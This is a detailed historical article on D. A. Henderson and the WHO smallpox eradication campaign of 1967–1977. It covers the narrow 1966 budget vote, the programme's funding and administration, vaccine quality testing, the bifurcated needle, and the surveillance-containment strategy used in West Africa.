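# D. A. Henderson and the World Health Organization's Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967–1977

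## Smallpox and the 1966 vote to pay for its eradication

The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme was the campaign by which the World Health Organization (WHO), the health agency of the United Nations, and its member states rid the world of smallpox. It began on 1 January 1967, and the last natural case occurred in Somalia in October 1977. Donald Ainslie (D. A.) Henderson, an American epidemiologist, directed it from Geneva for most of those years. Eradicating a disease means permanently reducing its cases to zero worldwide. Earlier campaigns against hookworm, yellow fever, yaws and malaria had not achieved this. In May 1966, WHO's members agreed to pay for another attempt, and the proposal passed with two more votes than it needed.

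### The disease

The variola virus causes smallpox. The severe form, variola major, killed a fifth or more of its victims. The mild form, variola minor, killed few, and health ministries in Brazil and the parts of Africa where it was the main form gave it low priority.

*Lessons and Benefits*, a chapter of the official history that WHO published in 1988 and Henderson helped to write, explains why smallpox was easier to stop than most viral diseases. Patients developed a rash so distinctive that villagers could recognise it, and people who caught the virus without falling visibly ill did not pass it on, so health workers could find nearly every source of infection by looking for rashes. The virus spread mainly through close contact with a patient who already had the rash. Fever usually began 10–14 days after infection and the rash a few days later, so about two to three weeks separated one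 generation of cases from the next, which gave health workers time to find a patient's contacts and vaccinate them. Survivors were immune, essentially for life, and did not become long-term carriers. No animal harboured the virus either, so once the last chain of infection in a country ended, smallpox could return only with a traveller. Efforts to eradicate yellow fever had failed because wild animals kept that virus circulating in the jungle, as investigators in Brazil found in 1932.

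The vaccine gave long protection and cost one or two cents a dose. In the 1950s Leslie Collier of the Lister Institute in London worked out how to freeze-dry it on a commercial scale, and the freeze-dried vaccine withstood 37°C for more than a month, as Henderson and Klepac write in *Lessons from the eradication of smallpox* (2013).

In 1967 smallpox was still endemic (spreading continuously without being brought in from outside) in 31 countries or territories, which together had more than a billion inhabitants. By later estimates, 10–15 million people caught it that year and perhaps 1.5–2 million died. Governments had reported just under 50,000 cases to WHO in 1964, and WHO's smallpox staff eventually concluded that such reports had included about 1 per cent of the true number.

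### How WHO takes decisions

Delegates of the member states meet each year as the World Health Assembly, where every state has one vote. The Assembly sets policy and approves the budget by a two-thirds majority. A smaller Executive Board examines proposals before they reach the Assembly. The Director-General heads the staff in Geneva and drafts the budget. Six regional offices handle most dealings with governments, and each regional director answers to a committee of the region's own member states. The Director-General could therefore propose a policy to the regions but not impose it, as Bhattacharya and Campani stress in *Re-assessing the Foundations* (2020). WHO also could not compel a government to carry out a programme, even one its own delegate had voted for.

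WHO's regular budget comes from compulsory assessments, and rich countries pay most of it. In 1967 the United States, the Soviet Union, West Germany, the United Kingdom and France together owed $33.5 million, close to two-thirds of the total, while 52 states paid the minimum of $21,320 each. States that paid very little could therefore outvote those that paid the most. Any further support had to come as voluntary contributions of cash, vaccine or equipment to WHO, or as bilateral aid from one government to another.

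### A programme without money, 1958–1966

WHO's first Director-General, Brock Chisholm, proposed a world campaign against smallpox in 1953, but the Assembly did not adopt it. Viktor Zhdanov, the Soviet deputy health minister, revived the idea in 1958, soon after his country returned to active membership. The Soviet Union had eliminated smallpox in 1936 through compulsory vaccination, but it recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because travellers kept bringing the virus in from Afghanistan and Iran. Zhdanov argued that every other smallpox-free country likewise had to keep vaccinating its whole population for as long as the disease survived anywhere. He thought it could be eradicated in ten years.

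The Assembly adopted the programme unanimously in 1959. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, the official history's chapter on these years, shows how little the vote committed anyone to. WHO's staff estimated that vaccinating the 977 million people in endemic areas would cost $97.7 million, or ten cents each. The smallpox allocation for 1960 was about $190,000 from all the funds WHO handled. No delegate remarked on the gap. The plan left the work and most of the cost to national governments. WHO assigned it one medical officer and a secretary, while 28 professionals at headquarters worked on malaria.

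Voluntary contributions were supposed to supply the rest. By the end of 1963 WHO had received $7,880 in cash and some 37 million doses of vaccine, most of them Soviet. In June 1963 it made an emergency appeal for India, which was at least 50 million doses a year short. Fifteen countries pledged about 15 million doses. Eighteen months later WHO had accepted only 6.6 million, because some batches failed quality tests and the tests could take 6 to 18 months. UNICEF, the United Nations children's fund, had spent heavily on malaria and declined to back a second mass campaign. Each year the Assembly complained of slow progress and asked the Director-General to find more money, and he wrote more letters requesting it.

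How much this mattered on the ground is disputed. Bhattacharya and Campani argue that historians close to the later campaign have dismissed a period of real gains. The number of countries or territories with endemic smallpox fell from 59 in 1959 to 31 in 1967, which supports their view. China, Iran, Thailand and Burma were among those that stopped the disease. Bhattacharya and Campani also argue that evidence from these years justified the larger programme, but that is harder to accept for the 1966 vote itself. A Pan American survey of 1965 did use such evidence, but WHO's headquarters knew little of what many countries had achieved. China, the largest success, was not a member and published almost nothing. The 1968 expert report they cite came after funding had begun.

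### The malaria precedent

In 1955 the Assembly had committed WHO to eradicating malaria, relying on DDT, an insecticide that kept killing mosquitoes for months after workers sprayed it on a wall. Donors and governments spent an estimated $1.4 billion on the effort between 1957 and 1967. From 1959 to 1966 WHO devoted 10.8 per cent of its regular budget to malaria and 0.2 per cent to smallpox.

By the mid-1960s the malaria campaign was in trouble. It had succeeded mainly in countries that were developing quickly or where mosquitoes bred for only part of the year, and it had left out sub-Saharan Africa altogether. A WHO expert committee reviewed 42 national programmes and found satisfactory progress in 12. The planners had neglected research into alternatives because they assumed that they already had the tools they needed and that the remaining work was administrative. Doubters met hostility.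 Wilbur Downs, who ran a malaria study in Mexico, recalled that when he raised local difficulties at a ministerial meeting, Fred Soper, the leading advocate of eradication in the Americas, took him by the neck and shook him.

The malaria campaign weakened support for smallpox eradication in two ways. Donors and scientists lost faith in eradication itself, and the microbiologist René Dubos predicted in 1965 that such programmes would end as "a curiosity item on library shelves". Health ministries had also come to resent the malaria services, which paid better, recruited many of the best staff and often reported directly to the head of state. Many officials concluded that any campaign against a single disease would weaken ordinary health care.

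### Measles vaccine and the American commitment

American support for smallpox eradication grew out of a measles vaccination project. In 1961 researchers from the US National Institutes of Health tested a new measles vaccine in Upper Volta, now Burkina Faso. Neighbouring governments wanted it too, and by 1965 the US Agency for International Development (USAID) had agreed to help 11 countries and asked the Communicable Disease Center (CDC) in Atlanta for staff. Henderson, who ran disease surveillance there, thought the project unsound because vaccinations would stop once American aid ended. Measles vaccine cost $1.75 a dose, and the countries could not afford even yellow fever vaccine at ten cents.

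Henderson and his colleagues made a counter-proposal that combined measles control with smallpox eradication in 18 countries of West and Central Africa. It would cost $35 million over five years, at least five times what USAID had in mind. In a 2008 interview printed in Hochman and Palmer's *Smallpox eradication and Brazil*, Henderson admitted that he had expected a refusal and wanted only to gain time for negotiation. USAID did refuse, but President Lyndon Johnson's staff needed an American initiative for the United Nations' International Cooperation Year, and the White House announced the whole plan in November 1965.

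The promise gave a bloc of African delegates a strong reason to speak and vote for the larger budget, and that may well have been enough to carry it, since the margin was only two votes. Henderson and Klepac state that the backing of the 18 African countries then made a favourable vote in the Assembly "a certainty", but the result was far too close for that.

### The vote of May 1966

Marcolino Candau, a Brazilian physician, had been Director-General since 1953. Voluntary donations had plainly failed, and a large increase in the regular budget risked leading members to reject the whole budget. He therefore divided the request into one part for WHO's ordinary work and a separate sum of $2,415,000 for smallpox in 1967, which members could accept or refuse on its own. If they refused, it would be clear to everyone that they would not pay for what their own resolutions on smallpox had called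 for.

Henderson and Isao Arita, the medical officer then in charge of smallpox at WHO, helped draft the supporting plan. It projected ten years of work at a cost of $180 million, including $48.5 million from abroad, and added systematic case reporting and investigation to mass vaccination. The Executive Board considered the plan in January 1966 and backed a special appropriation in principle, though most members thought $1 million was ample for the first year.

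In May the Assembly considered a full budget of $51,515,000. Candau put this at 15.8 per cent above the 1966 level, including that year's supplementary estimates. Without the smallpox money, the increase would have been about 10 per cent. Eugène Aujaleu, the French delegate, argued on principle that WHO should not grow faster than the economies of its main contributors. He moved a ceiling of $50 million, with about $1 million for smallpox, and Canada, Italy, Turkey and the Soviet Union supported him. The United States proposed a compromise of $50,415,000, with $1.4 million for smallpox. Pakistan, where the disease was endemic, was among the countries that supported the compromise. Nineteen developing countries, along with Finland, Norway, Sweden and Switzerland, spoke in favour of Candau's figure.

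| Proposal | Total budget | For smallpox | For | Against | Abstaining | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | $50,000,000 | about $1 million | 18 | 66 | 17 | 56 |
| United States | $50,415,000 | $1.4 million | 36 | 54 | 7 | 60 |
| Director-General | $51,515,000 | $2,415,000 | 60 | 26 | 12 | 58 |

Without the smallpox money, the three budgets were almost the same, at $49.0 or $49.1 million. Nearly all of the savings proposed by the French and American delegates would therefore have come from smallpox, whatever principle they invoked. Candau's budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast for or against, so abstentions lowered the threshold. It would have failed if five of the twelve abstainers had voted no. No WHO budget had ever passed so narrowly. The smallpox money averaged less than $60,000 for each of the 41 countries in the plan, and WHO's yearly spending on smallpox from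 its own budget seldom exceeded that first total in constant dollars, according to *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history.

### Why states that stood to gain resisted

WHO's staff had shown each member what the smallpox budget item would cost it. The United States would pay an extra $801,660 a year. At the time, it believed it spent $20 million a year on routine smallpox vaccination, and later studies put the full cost of keeping the disease out at almost $150 million. The United Kingdom, which spent $650,000 a year on routine vaccination, would pay an extra $165,210 a year. It had also spent $3.8 million on outbreaks that travellers brought in during 1962–63, enough to cover its extra payment for 23 years.

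These comparisons make the programme look slightly better than it was, because the savings would begin only after eradication, and until then a country would pay for both the programme and its own smallpox precautions. If the work took ten years, and only the next ten years of savings are counted, without interest, the United States would pay $8 million to save $200 million. The money would be well spent if it raised the chance of eradication by at least 4 percentage points. With the $35 million for West Africa included, the required increase is about 22 points, or 3 using the later estimate of American costs. Britain would pay $1.65 million to save $6.5 million, which requires an increase of 25 points, or 16 if eradication also spared it one more outbreak as expensive as that of 1962–63. A British official who had watched malaria eradication failing could reasonably have doubted that an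 extra $2.4 million a year would raise the chance of success that much, but an American official had much less reason for doubt.

Most industrialised states opposed large increases in the budgets of United Nations agencies as a matter of policy, and they treated smallpox as one more increase. American policy also held that WHO should give technical advice and leave material help to other channels, which is why the United States could promise $35 million of bilateral aid while trying to cut $1 million from WHO's budget. Some poorer states struggled to find the convertible currency for their assessments. *Lessons and Benefits* adds a reason that applies to prevention generally, which is that governments plan only three to five years ahead and get no credit for illnesses they prevent. Free-riding, the usual explanation when states underpay for a common good, fits this case less well because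 an assessment binds every member. A vote for the budget brought in the whole $2,415,000 in return for one country's share, which was a third for the United States and 7 per cent for Britain.

The Soviet Union had pressed for eradication since 1958, so it was odd that it voted for the smallest budget figure proposed. After the larger figure passed, it promised 25 million doses of vaccine a year. The most likely explanation is that the Soviet Union, the second-largest contributor to the regular budget, preferred to give in kind and on its own terms.

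### Candau's doubts

Candau presented the full sum to the Assembly although he did not believe the programme would work. In Henderson's recollection, he feared that a second failed eradication campaign would destroy the credibility of WHO and of public health. He also thought success would require vaccinating almost everyone alive, and he had worked in Brazil and knew of groups in the Amazon that went twenty or thirty years without meeting an outsider. His view of what success required was reasonable given the advice he had. In 1964 WHO's own expert committee on smallpox had noted that the disease persisted in India despite reported coverage above 80 per cent, and had set the target at 100 per cent of the population. The committee was mistaken, since many of the reported vaccinations had failed or had never taken place, and the field campaigns later showed that teams could stop transmission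 without reaching everybody.

Candau was also concerned about basic health services, the permanent clinics and staff that treat every kind of illness. After the vote he warned the regional directors against imposing another separate service like the one for malaria, and told them that success would depend on how far each country's basic services had developed. Henderson later agreed that the malaria campaign had harmed those services. But strengthening them could use up money meant for smallpox. In August 1966 two of Candau's deputies told the regional offices to consider spending smallpox money on basic services, where the need was so large that it could have absorbed almost any amount, according to the official history.

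Arita and Henderson, who drafted the plan, remembered Candau differently. Bhattacharya and Campani compare their memoirs. Arita describes Candau defending the goal of eradication before the Executive Board in January 1966, while Henderson describes him working behind the scenes to derail it. Candau's decision to present the smallpox budget separately fits either account, because it gave the programme its first real chance of funding but also made it easy for opponents to reject. After the budget passed, according to Henderson, Candau asked for an American to run the programme so that the United States would share the blame when it failed. The US Surgeon General told Henderson to go to Geneva or resign.

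## How Henderson's unit ran the programme from Geneva

### Henderson's appointment

Henderson was 38 when he took up the post in November 1966. Since 1955 he had worked at CDC with its chief epidemiologist, Alexander Langmuir. Langmuir's method, which he called surveillance, was to collect reports of a disease continuously, analyse them, and send the results to everyone who had supplied the reports or needed to act on the findings. His staff had applied it in the United States to malaria, diphtheria and poliomyelitis. No country with endemic smallpox had a national system for investigating and stopping outbreaks. Henderson helped write the method into the 1966 plan, and from 1967 the programme measured its progress by the number of cases left, whereas earlier campaigns had counted vaccinations.

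Senior WHO officials thought a smallpox campaign required enough vaccine and money for mass vaccination, but little expert advice or coordination between countries. They also objected to a section on research, and gave way only after the drafters added a sentence expressing the hope that national funds would pay for it. In October 1965 Henderson and Arita warned Karel Raška, the Czechoslovak director of WHO's Division of Communicable Diseases, that the proposed staff was "far less than adequate". They pointed out that more than half of the foreign money for supplies and equipment depended on gifts, and they already sensed conflicts with three regional offices.

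In July 1966, two months after the Assembly voted the money, senior staff cut the headquarters budget for smallpox. Travel fell from $6,400 to $2,400, enough for about three trips of three weeks each, and consultants' time from 23 months to 3. Research fell from $30,000 to $12,000, and another unit was to control it. According to *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, Henderson told Candau that he doubted he could manage a worldwide programme on those terms, and offered to withdraw. Candau and his deputies considered letting him go, but Raška prevailed, and WHO restored the money and approved a staff of seven. Henderson later recalled that Candau had wanted an American in charge, which may have given Candau a reason to keep him.

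### Ten people in Geneva

For most of the programme, the Smallpox Eradication unit consisted of four medical officers, an administrative officer, a technical officer and four secretaries. The national campaigns employed as many as 150,000 people at times. WHO's own professional smallpox staff, including short-term consultants, did not exceed 150 in any year, with at most six in Geneva and seven in the regional offices, according to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*. Henderson asked for more posts in Geneva but did not get them, partly because member states wanted to keep headquarters small. It helped that Henderson, Arita and the administrative officer, John Copland, each stayed for more than ten years.

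Henderson's unit had no power to compel governments, so it had to make itself useful to them. Its staff aimed to answer every request from the field within 48 hours and kept needles, vaccine and specimen kits in Geneva ready to send. In July 1967 they issued a handbook, labelled a draft because they expected field staff to depart from it. That September they began publishing surveillance reports, which eventually appeared every two or three weeks in WHO's *Weekly Epidemiological Record* and showed health officials everywhere which countries were making progress. Twice a month they also sent out field workers' own accounts of what they had tried.

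When officials failed to act, WHO staff appealed to their superiors, sometimes to the head of state. They often had to, because many health ministers did not sit in the cabinet. A health ministry delegate could vote for eradication in Geneva while planning officials at home, who controlled the money, had never heard the case for it.

WHO's advisers in the countries had to spend at least a third of their time in the field, and their superiors checked their tour diaries where necessary. Advisers who rarely left the capital came under pressure to leave the programme. The Geneva staff were away 50 to 70 per cent of the time, and work at headquarters suffered. They had little time to visit donors, compare methods of control, or spend two or three months demonstrating surveillance in a country that had never tried it. According to the official history, more of this work would almost certainly have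 brought eradication sooner. Some routines were also hazardous by later standards. A secretary, Celia Sands, unpacked the weekly specimens from suspected smallpox patients at an ordinary desk in an open room, then sent them to a laboratory in Atlanta one week and one in Moscow the next.

### Conflicts with the regional offices

WHO's rules required all letters between Geneva and a country to pass through the regional office. An adviser there drafted a new letter for a superior to sign, WHO's representative in the country put the question to the health ministry, and the answer came back by the same route. Geneva seldom received a reply in less than several months. Henderson's staff avoided this delay by having field workers copy important messages directly to Geneva, and by sending copies of their own replies directly to the field. When Uganda ran short of vaccine, the staff dealt with the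 shortage in days, while a telex through the official channels then took eight or nine weeks.

The regional offices also hired the field staff. At first they ignored Geneva's suggestions as often as they accepted them. One office assigned a well-qualified epidemiologist, whom the unit had spent months recruiting, to a different programme. The Americas and the Eastern Mediterranean appointed full-time smallpox advisers at once, and South-East Asia followed a year later. The African office, which had the most countries and some of the weakest health services, left smallpox to an adviser who was also responsible for tuberculosis or for all communicable diseases. Henderson's unit held a planning meeting with the regional advisers every year, but it had to pay their fares and ask each regional director's permission for them to attend.

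Henderson helped to write the history that records these complaints, and it gives little of the regional directors' side. Their position was defensible, because their offices existed to answer requests from governments, most of which had many other diseases to deal with. Unlike a tuberculosis programme, smallpox eradication in one country depended on what its neighbours did, and few people in the regional offices had worked on anything like it.

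### Who controlled the regular budget

Candau assigned more than 90 per cent of the 1967 smallpox allocation to the four regions where the disease was endemic. A regional director could then move money between projects within the region, but only the Director-General could move it between regions, and he seldom did. The unit did not know how much money smallpox would receive in a given year until WHO distributed the printed budget.

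In its first two years the programme had difficulty spending its money. The South-East Asia region, which included India, spent only $295,281 of its $815,030 in 1967, although India reported 64 per cent of the world's cases that year. Delegates who had doubted in 1966 that WHO could use $2.4 million straight away were partly right. Governments had to agree plans first, and vehicles took 12 to 18 months to arrive. The unit proposed buying a reserve fleet, as UNICEF did, but WHO refused.

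The regional director for South-East Asia agreed to release money he could not spend, and the unit used it in other regions and to buy vaccination instruments. The director for Africa refused, so his unspent money went back to headquarters when the financial year ended in December. The unit had just spent nearly all the cash gifts in WHO's special account for smallpox on travel, consultants and training materials. WHO's finance staff charged those costs to the returned African money instead, which refilled the special account. They did much the same almost every year afterwards, and because the gifts could be carried over from year to year, Henderson had a small cash reserve for emergencies.

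By 1969 most campaigns had started and money was short. "I am afraid the honeymoon is over with respect to finances," Henderson wrote that February. He suggested that the Americas, which had gained from South-East Asia's surplus in 1967, might now release some funds in return, but the region declined. In 1970 his staff worked out new regional shares with the regional offices, but Candau would not approve them. The Americas had $569,000 budgeted for a year in which Henderson estimated it could use no more than $300,000. The region's director accepted the figures but wanted something in exchange, because he needed money for malaria. Candau left the 1971 shares unchanged. From 1972 WHO stopped reserving a set sum for smallpox, and regional directors could spend as much or as little on it as they chose.

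The accounts in *The Intensified Programme, 1967-1980* suggest that this did less harm than one might expect. South-East Asia's share of WHO's regular spending on smallpox rose from 19 per cent in 1971 to 51 per cent in 1975, roughly the shift Henderson had wanted, though part of the rise came from Bangladesh joining the region in 1972. However, total spending from the regular budget fell by about a fifth over the same years, after inflation.

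The cuts also made it harder to ask for donations. In November 1974 Halfdan Mahler, who had succeeded Candau the year before, appealed to donors for an extra $3.3 million. Two months later Henderson found that the proposed budget for 1976–77 cut WHO's own smallpox allocations by 29 per cent. He told Mahler that he found it difficult "to contrive a suitable answer" in case the Executive Board asked why. The Board did ask, but the proposed budget did not change.

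The programme came closest to running out of money in early 1976, when Ethiopia was the only country with known smallpox. On 17 February Henderson wrote to the regional director for the Eastern Mediterranean that funds for Bangladesh would run out by the end of March and funds for Ethiopia by April or May. He had expected donors to come forward as success neared, but they had not. USAID gave $3 million for Ethiopia during 1976–77, and Australia, Austria, Finland, West Germany and Japan added smaller sums.

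### What the programme cost and who paid

| Source | Amount, 1967–1979 | Share of international aid |
|---|---|---|
| WHO regular budget | $33.6 million | 34% |
| Voluntary contributions through WHO | $37.6 million | 38% |
| Bilateral aid | $24.3 million | 25% |
| Other United Nations bodies | $2.5 million | 3% |
| **All international aid** | **$98.0 million** | **100%** |
| Endemic countries' own spending | about $200 million | – |

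The 1966 plan forecast $48.5 million of international aid for 1967–1976, and actual aid in those years came to about $77 million. Total aid to the programme was about twice the forecast, but that total includes money given outside the ten years. The planners had also left out inflation. With the adjustment that WHO applied to its own smallpox spending, the $77 million is about $63 million in 1967 dollars, or 30 per cent above the forecast. That is a fairly small error, given how little reliable information the planners had on the amount of smallpox.

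The figure of $200 million for the endemic countries is much rougher. It is based on accounts from Bangladesh, Ethiopia, India and Indonesia and on less complete data from elsewhere. According to *Lessons and Benefits*, few of these countries had to spend significantly more than they already did on smallpox control, so much of the $200 million was probably not an extra cost of eradication.

The United States gave $25.0 million beyond its assessed contributions, most of it as bilateral aid to West and Central Africa. Sweden came second with $15.7 million, including more than $9 million for India in 1974–1976. Britain gave $1.0 million, and UNICEF gave $0.4 million, none of it after 1972. Bilateral aid supplied over half of all international money until 1970 and then dwindled, while large cash gifts began only in 1974. International spending was at its lowest, $5.0 million, in 1973, as the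 hardest campaigns in Asia were starting. Raising money was difficult partly because most Assembly delegates came from health ministries, while separate development agencies held the aid money and often did not know what the Assembly had asked for. The unit had no professional fundraiser, and its staff later found that every contribution had required personal appeals, often several.

### The value of the Soviet vaccine

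The Soviet Union ranks third, with $8.8 million for 1967–1979, but that figure understates its contribution. It donated more than 1,400 million doses of vaccine between 1958 and 1979, most of them directly to other governments. Producing a thousand doses in an industrialised country cost an estimated $30–40 in the early 1970s, which would make the Soviet vaccine worth $42–56 million.

About 700 million of the doses went to Afghanistan, Burma, India and other countries in 1961–1966, before the Intensified Programme began. That leaves roughly 700 million for the years the accounts cover. At the same price, those doses were worth $21–28 million, about two and a half to three times the credited sum.

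The gap comes from the way WHO valued gifts. Each donor set its own price on what it gave through WHO. Most chose $10–16 per thousand doses, although a few went as high as $256, and the Soviet total works out at about $13. Valued at production cost, the Soviet contribution would be close to the American one, although the American figure, which includes more than 190 million doses, would also rise by a few million dollars. Nobody knows what the vaccine cost the Soviet Union to make, so none of these figures is firm. Even so, ranking donors by dollars credited clearly puts the Soviet Union too low.

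### Testing the vaccine

The planners had assumed that the world already had enough good vaccine. In February 1967 Arita sent questionnaires to 77 laboratories that made freeze-dried vaccine or planned to, and 59 replied. WHO's standard required 100 million infectious units of virus per millilitre, even after four weeks at 37°C. Only 31 reported that their last three batches had all been strong enough when fresh, and only 16 reported that all three were still strong enough after the heat test. These were the laboratories' own results, and some tested a batch simply by vaccinating ten children and counting how many reacted.

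Of 35 batches of vaccine that producers offered for the programme, 22 failed independent tests, including some from industrialised countries. The unit concluded that at most 10 per cent of the vaccine in use in endemic countries met the standard, according to *Smallpox Vaccine and Vaccination in the Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme*.

WHO had no authority over vaccine that a country made for itself or received from another government, and its officials had regarded bilateral gifts as a private matter between the two countries. A 1958 resolution told the Director-General to make sure that any vaccine WHO accepted was of good quality. Henderson's unit relied on this resolution and applied it to every vaccine used in a programme that WHO supported. WHO had no laboratories of its own, so the Connaught Laboratories in Toronto and the National Institute of Public Health at Bilthoven in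 the Netherlands did the testing. Some directors of vaccine-producing laboratories refused to send samples, and senior WHO staff had to take the matter up with the directors' governments.

The unit also helped vaccine producers to improve. In March 1968 it brought together experts from five laboratories to write a manual of simple production methods. The Lister Institute, which led the field, would not let them visit for fear of losing trade secrets, but it lent them the head of its vaccine department. Consultants then visited laboratories in the endemic countries repeatedly. Meanwhile the unit cut the time for testing and accepting a donated batch to between six and eight weeks. In 1969 Arita's staff found that heating vaccine at 100°C for an hour predicted its stability as well as four weeks at 37°C, which shortened the testing.

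The share of tested vaccine batches that passed rose from 36 per cent in 1967 to 82 per cent in 1970 and 94 per cent in 1973. The official history dates full success to 1971, when it says all vaccine in national programmes outside Brazil met the standard. Its tables, however, show that about one batch in eight from producers outside the Americas still failed in 1972, although failed batches did not necessarily reach the field.

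WHO relied entirely on donations for the vaccine it distributed, and until 1973 it often had only enough to send a country two or three months' supply. When smallpox reached Yugoslavia in 1972, the unit sent all the vaccine it had in cold storage, half a million doses.

### The bifurcated needle

A new needle allowed each vial of vaccine to be used for four times as many people. Benjamin Rubin, of Wyeth Laboratories in Philadelphia, had the eye of a sewing needle ground down to form a two-pronged fork. When a vaccinator dipped the fork in vaccine, a droplet containing a quarter of the usual dose stayed between the prongs. Wyeth patented the needle in 1965 and waived its royalties on needles made for WHO.

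Rubin had designed the bifurcated needle for single use, with the vaccinator pressing it against the skin. Henderson and Arita devised a simpler technique, in which the vaccinator held the needle upright and quickly jabbed one small spot 15 times, hard enough to draw a trace of blood. The prongs kept the needle from going too deep. In trials in Egypt, Kenya and Liberia, 98 to 100 per cent of people vaccinated for the first time developed the sore that showed the vaccine had worked. WHO had the needle remade in harder steel so that vaccinators could sterilise and reuse it many times. A thousand needles cost $5, and a villager could learn the method in 10 to 15 minutes.

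The alternative was the jet injector, a pedal-powered device that forced vaccine into the skin under high pressure. Henderson had helped to test it on volunteers in 1962, and it was central to CDC's plans for West Africa. In a 1965 trial in two Brazilian towns, workers with injectors vaccinated 44.5 people an hour each, compared with 8 for workers with ordinary needles. The comparison overstated the injector's advantage, because the injector team called people to collecting points while the needle team went from house to house. The needle team also reached more of its town, 90 per cent compared with 79 per cent.

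The injector was also heavy, expensive and hard to repair. Its speed seldom helped, because a team could rarely gather more than 2,000–3,000 people in a day, and one vaccinator with a bifurcated needle could vaccinate 1,000–1,500 in a well-organised campaign. Injectors remained in use mainly in Brazil, Zaire and West and Central Africa, where campaigns had begun with them in 1967–68. The African teams also kept them because they were giving measles or tuberculosis vaccine at the same time. Elsewhere the needle had replaced them by 1969, and WHO bought about 50 million needles between 1967 and 1976.

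## The field campaigns, from West Africa to the last case in Somalia

### Surveillance and containment

The field campaigns combined mass vaccination with surveillance and containment, and the balance between them shifted as staff learned how smallpox spread. In mass vaccination, teams tried to reach at least 80 per cent of a population, whether or not anyone was ill. When 80 per cent of people are immune, a patient who would otherwise infect five others infects one on average, and any less contagious disease dies out. That level of immunity should stop smallpox, because one patient rarely infected as many as three others, according to Lane (2006) in *Mass Vaccination and Surveillance/Containment in the Eradication of Smallpox*. Measles would keep spreading, because one case often caused six or more.

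The calculation assumed that unvaccinated people were scattered among the rest, but they often lived in clusters. In the Nigerian town of Abakaliki, a survey found that vaccination had succeeded in 88 per cent of the population. Smallpox then broke out and infected 33 people, most of them members of a church that refused vaccination.

Surveillance and containment began with the patient. In its developed form it had six steps:

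1. Find cases. Clinics in Nigeria reported only about 5 per cent of them, so workers took pictures of smallpox patients to markets and schools and asked whether anyone had seen a similar rash.
2. Confirm the diagnosis. A trained worker examined the patient and, once cases were rare, sent a specimen to a laboratory.
3. Trace the source. Investigators asked where the patient had been in the 7 to 17 days before falling ill and alerted health officials there, because the outbreak that had infected the patient might still be spreading.
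4. Isolate the patient, preferably at home. Families hid patients from Africa's smallpox hospitals, where nursing was poor and many died. In South Asia, according to the article *Smallpox*, the programme supplied food and hired a guard to stay day and night until the patient's scabs had fallen off.
5. Vaccinate contacts, then neighbours. Vaccination within about three days of exposure could still prevent the disease. Teams often went on to vaccinate the whole village in case they had missed a contact, and in South Asia they covered every village within 5 kilometres.
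6. Watch the contacts, and isolate anyone who developed a fever before they could infect others.

Supervisors in Asia recorded how long it took to detect each outbreak and how long the outbreak lasted once containment began. Case totals were a poor measure of a team's work because they rose whenever searching improved.

### Foege in eastern Nigeria

William Foege, an American doctor who had worked as a medical missionary in Nigeria, led CDC's work in the country's Eastern Region. In November 1966 he and two colleagues began training staff there while they waited for vehicles and supplies. Early in December a missionary told them of smallpox in a small village. They borrowed transport and vaccinated people in the village and along nearby roads, and the outbreak ended within four weeks, after 19 cases. Missionaries with their own radio network helped the team find two more outbreaks, of 14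 and 5 cases, which the team stopped within three weeks.

These dates come from *Western and Central Africa*, the official history's chapter on the region. Lane puts the discovery in early 1967, while Foege (2011), in *House on Fire*, says only that he and his colleagues first used the method in Nigeria "in 1966 and 1967". December 1966 is more likely, since the official account is the most detailed and the four weeks of containment it describes would have run into January.

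Foege's team expected many more outbreaks in the area but found none. The last recorded epidemic there had been in 1950, although few people living away from the roads had been vaccinated since. The staff then arranged for clinics and missions to report every week by radio. Most cases were along the region's northern edge, so the teams went there and vaccinated everyone they could, including 46,500 people in Abakaliki in a week. By the end of June 1967 transmission appeared to have stopped, although they had vaccinated only 750,000 of the region's 12 million people.

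Most of those 750,000 people received vaccine in mass campaigns in the infected districts, though the result is often credited to containment alone. Smallpox was also easy to eliminate in this region, because the disease seems to have reached most of the area only when travellers brought it from the north. The region had seceded as Biafra on 30 May, and civil war soon halted the work, but laboratories found no smallpox in any specimen from Biafra during the war.

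Very little in Foege's method was new apart from the order of its steps. The British physician C. W. Dixon had stopped an outbreak in Tripolitania, in what is now Libya, shortly after the Second World War by vaccinating the people in patients' tents and, if he had vaccine left, those in the surrounding tents. The 1966 plan already required surveillance, and Foege writes that containment was always meant to follow mass vaccination. In its 1966 manual, CDC told staff in heavily infected countries to investigate "comparatively few of the many outbreaks" and to pursue every case only after mass vaccination had made cases rare. Foege's team had evidence that they could pursue every outbreak from the start, even where few people were immune.

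### The end of smallpox in West Africa

CDC's programme covered about 20 countries with some 110 million people. By June 1968 its teams had vaccinated 40 million of them. Foege, by then in Atlanta, proposed that the countries that still had smallpox give priority to finding and containing outbreaks, starting in September and October, when the disease was at its yearly low. Each chain of infection broken then would prevent a larger number of cases in the dry season. Every country but Nigeria adopted the plan in July. Recorded cases rose from 197 in August to 289 in September as the searches began, and then fell steadily. Active searching accounted for 67 per cent of the cases found in October, up from 5 per cent in the first half of the year.

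By late 1969 the region seemed free of smallpox, and the staff arranged a celebration for the end of March 1970. On 21 March, as they prepared to leave for it, a 14-year-old girl with smallpox entered a hospital in northern Nigeria. She came from Amayo, a town of 1,400 people, where searchers found 48 more cases. Families there had been hiding patients for months. One village chief denied knowing of any cases until his granddaughter walked out of the house with smallpox sores. The region's last known case occurred in May 1970.

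Lane credits the change of strategy with this success, including in northern Nigeria. The official history is more cautious, and the evidence mostly supports it. By the time the new strategy took effect, teams had vaccinated some 60 million people, giving priority to the most infected areas. Northern Nigeria, the main remaining source of smallpox, chose to finish its mass campaign first, and vaccination did not slow elsewhere. Lane's best evidence is from Sierra Leone, where 7 of 13 districts were free of smallpox before mass vaccination was due to start.

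*Western and Central Africa* concludes that mass vaccination "probably played the more decisive role" in the region. It adds that most other African programmes relied largely on mass vaccination and also succeeded surprisingly fast. Mass vaccination alone might therefore have been enough in much of Africa, where people lived farther apart and travelled less than in South Asia, and where many villagers already isolated smallpox patients.

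### India and Bangladesh

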